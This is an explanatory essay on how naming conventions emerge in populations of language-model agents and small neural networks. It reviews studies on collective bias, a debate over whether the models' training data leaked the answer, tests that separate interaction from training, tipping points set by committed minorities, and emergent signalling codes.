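Some options won more often than others, even when a model tested alone had no preference between them. The researchers call this *collective bias*. A simple mechanism could produce it. For example, a model might pick F and J equally often in its first round, but pick F 60% of the time after any mismatch. A test with an empty history would find no bias, yet a population of such agents would drift towards F. The bias comes from the model's training, but it appears only when agents interact.

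Committed minorities could also overturn a settled choice. Passaro and colleagues give the share required as 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

### Had the models seen the game before?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. One concerns the deletion rule, under which the simulation's code keeps only the last name a pair matched on. This automatically makes a later match on that name more likely, and they consider it trivial that a model then picks the name again.

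Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the rule is a standard part of the game. They also point out that agreement within pairs can hinder wider agreement. If Ada and Ben settle on F while Cara and Dan settle on J, and all of them stick to what worked, Ada and Cara will choose different letters when they meet.

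Other work on language models supports part of this reply. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, kept the standard game but had a language model decide whether the listener accepted a name. If it said yes, both agents deleted their other names. Let π be the chance that it accepts a name already on its list, and φ the chance that it accepts one that isn't. When two names are left, the researchers' theory predicts a steady pull towards agreement only if

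3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

In the standard game π is 1 and φ is 0, so the left side is 2. If a listener ignored its list and accepted every name with the same probability *q*, the left side would be *q* − 1, which is never positive. So deletion creates the pull only if listeners also treat familiar names differently from unfamiliar ones. The standard rule already makes them do this, and to that extent Barrie and Törnberg are right that agreement is easy to produce.

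De Nobili and colleagues' prompt gave the model its list and asked "Do we add *w* to the list?", where *w* was the proposed name, without mentioning a game, a partner or points. Even at the least random setting, Phi-3 accepted names already on its list only about 75% of the time, and at the most random setting about 30%. The wording may be partly responsible, since "no" is a sensible answer when the name is already there. This is a further reason not to conclude much from how quickly a particular model reaches agreement.

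Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that the models' training data may have included text about such games. They gave 14 models the description of the game and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Each model answered ten times. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would settle on one option. The populations might therefore be reproducing a result from the research literature. In the abstract, Barrie and Törnberg go further and call data leakage the better explanation. The questions alone can't establish this, because a model that can describe the result may not be using it when it plays.

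Ashery and colleagues make several points in response:

- Knowing that players should match does not reveal whether to choose F or J.
- The models thought they were playing against one opponent. When the researchers asked them directly, every answer from every model said so. A model that kept its first successful choice for good, as GPT-4.1 recommended, would prevent a large population from agreeing.
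- A population following a script towards a fixed ending would not let a minority change the result.
- Some populations of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned a settled choice without any dissenters, which is not what a player who knew the textbook answer would do.

The first two points are convincing. The third rules out a fixed ending but not a learned strategy, because a minority could also tip agents that had learned to copy their recent partners, as in the calculation above. The fourth shows that these agents did not follow the textbook, but it creates a different problem. If a population drifts away from one option even when everyone uses it, the option that replaces it has no workable alternative among those agents, although the game's payoffs are the same for both.

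Where a model learned to coordinate is a separate question from why it chose a particular word. Most people know before their first driving lesson that they should keep to the same side as everyone else, but the side is still a convention. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite evidence that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games. Their objection matters if researchers want to use language models to explain how conventions arose among people, but it matters much less to whether the models' own words are conventions, unless training also determined the words and not just the strategy.

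Barrie and Törnberg would want a new game that no model could have read about, or strict control over the training data, before they accepted that the models organise themselves. They don't think disguising the options with unusual characters would be enough, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable.

### Four tests of where the word came from

Other tests can show whether interaction or training selected the word:

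| Test | If interaction selected it | If training selected it |
|---|---|---|
| **Use meaningless labels** | Agents still agree, after some mismatches | Agents agree slowly or not at all, unless they share a preference even among nonsense words |
| **Shuffle the options for each agent** | Little changes | Agreement slows if agents had been choosing by position |
| **Repeat the run** | Different words win | The same word wins |
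| **Add a committed minority** | A large enough minority can establish another word, which then lasts | The population returns to its favourite |

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows why shuffling the list of names matters. In populations of 24, agents chose from ten names and could remember their last five interactions. In ten of twelve models, most or all runs ended in agreement. Six models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect it. Bin Tareaf had complete records for five of these six, and in all five the first twenty pairs always matched on the first name in the list. Two agents choosing at random would match one time in ten.

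Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program had also replaced unreadable answers with the first name. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with random names. The same five models now took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, so they had to settle some differences. But they still agreed on the same name as before, which means they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position.

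The one model trained to reason, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, settled on the name A when the list of names had a fixed order and on E when the order was shuffled. These two names suggest that all the names were letters. If so, they were not quite meaningless, because A comes first in the alphabet regardless of the list's order.

The instructions also affected whether the models agreed. Phi-3 agreed in 90% of runs when one sentence described the agent's character, but never when the same description appeared in a table. Llama 3.1 8B never agreed in the basic version, but always did when the prompt told it to be self-interested. These were small models that run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf makes no claim about the leading models.

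### When the same word always wins

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history of recent rounds. They then simulated populations that followed those probabilities, which let them repeat runs thousands of times. They used four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", chosen because models were likely to favor one word over the other.

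Populations sometimes strengthened the model's initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference when the model had none at the start. Qwen and Phi populations tended to settle on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his", though all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies. The rewards can't explain this difference because they were the same for all four models.

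The winning word was more predictable in larger populations. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest population shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. O'Connor's entropy measure would fall from 0.95 bits to 0.86, 0.14 and 0.

Suppose agents choose between two words at random in the first round, and the favoured word wins whenever at least 45% of them start with it. In a group of 24, its share falls below that level by chance 27% of the time. In a group of 10,000, this practically never happens. A small group can therefore settle on either word, while a large one almost always settles on the favoured word.

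This doesn't mean that the losing word couldn't have served. Passaro and colleagues tested that directly, using the same recorded probabilities. They started populations of 10,000 agents in complete agreement on one word, then measured how many committed dissenters it took to overturn it. When all the agents could meet each other, the median shares were:

| Model | To overturn the less favoured word | To overturn the favoured word |
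|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 10.2% | 16.6% |
| **QwQ-32B (Qwen)** | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| **Phi-4** | 26.2% | 28.8% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.2% | 23.7% |

For the first three models, a population that had settled on the less favoured word would usually keep it unless a substantial minority intervened. The favoured word is therefore a convention in much Lewis's sense, even if every large population reaches it. Entropy is low here because the agents share a bias, rather than because they lack alternatives.

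Llama is an exception because its less favoured words were barely stable, and the medians leave out cases where they were not stable at all. Llama populations that began in full agreement on "short" switched to "tall" even when there were no dissenters. Among these agents "short" is not a stable alternative to "tall", so it is hard to call "tall" a convention. It isn't a rule-enforced solution either, since the rewards for the two words are identical and other competent agents could keep using "short".

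Changing which agents interact can also change which word wins, though it rarely does. Passaro and colleagues compared fully connected populations with three other kinds of network. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in all four. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" won every run when all 10,000 agents could meet, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had only four neighbours. The model, words and rewards were the same in both cases, so the pattern of interaction must have made the difference.

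The share of dissenters needed also depends on their positions in the network. In a network where some agents had far more contacts than others, the median share needed was 3% if the dissenters had the most contacts, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

Bin Tareaf compared the models' tipping points with those of people. In seven of the twelve models, a minority of some tested size overturned the established name in at least half the runs. Two of the seven tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more, so none fell in the human range of 21 to 25%. In a population of 24, one agent is about 4% and five are 20.8%, so the two models at 20% were very close to that range. The human range comes from a single experiment, but the five higher figures suggest that established names are harder to overturn in most of these models than among people. That is a reason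 not to use the models as stand-ins for people, but it doesn't stop the names from being conventions.

### Codes that agents build for themselves

Language models already know human languages when they start these games. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (November 2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues trained small neural networks that started with no language. In each round, a speaker sees several colours or pictures and sends one of 100 symbols to indicate one of them, and a listener has to pick out the one indicated. Both agents then learn from the result, and the listener also learns to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol.

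The researchers measured how often the listener was right and, separately, how likely two agents were to use the same symbol for the same scene. With populations of ten, the results were:

| Population | Colours: listener right | Colours: same symbol | Faces: listener right | Faces: same symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents take turns speaking and imitate each other** | 99% | 93% | 97% | 83% |
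| **Agents take turns speaking without imitating** | 99.5% | 76% | 99% | 68% |
| **Five agents always speak and five always listen** | 97% | 6% | 89% | 14% |

In the last kind of population, the speakers mostly used different symbols and the listeners learned them all, so communication can succeed without a shared vocabulary. Each speaker still has something like a convention with its listeners, but the population does not have one language. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) describes a related result for simple learners that choose their own partners. Some send with one code, receive with another, and seek out partners that do the opposite.

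Taking turns gives agents a reason to share a vocabulary, because an agent that listens now will have to speak later. Shared vocabularies also helped newcomers. In populations of 100 that learned the colour game without imitation, a new listener needed about 10,000 interactions to reach 95% success, compared with fewer than 5,000 with the strongest imitation.

Some features of these languages hardly varied between runs. In ten runs of the colour game with turn-taking and imitation, an average of 8.8 symbols made up 95% of use, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Without imitation the average was 20.5, so vocabulary size depends on how the agents learn as well as on the task.

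In one population trained on faces, symbol 71 was associated with smiling, young and blond people, and symbol 93 with men who had grey hair. Before training, the two symbols differed only in the networks' random starting weights. If every agent swapped its uses of 71 and 93, the population would communicate just as well.

Agents built on language models show a similar split. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4 mini invented three-letter codes for objects that differed in colour, shape and size. The prompt called for consistent conventions but didn't specify them. When the agents kept private notebooks, at least one letter position came to stand for a single feature in each of three runs, but the pairing of positions with features varied between runs.

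It is less clear whether the agents could have grouped the faces differently. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents processed the faces with DINOv2, a pretrained image-recognition network, so how it sorts pictures may have shaped their categories. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, used the same network to teach agents nonsense words such as "mimsy". They easily learned a word for one kind of object or for two that looked alike, but did little better than chance with a word that covered two very different kinds. Agents taught with separate examples came to agree on how to use the words, mainly because they all represented the pictures in the same way. Training populations with different image networks would show whether other groupings work equally well.
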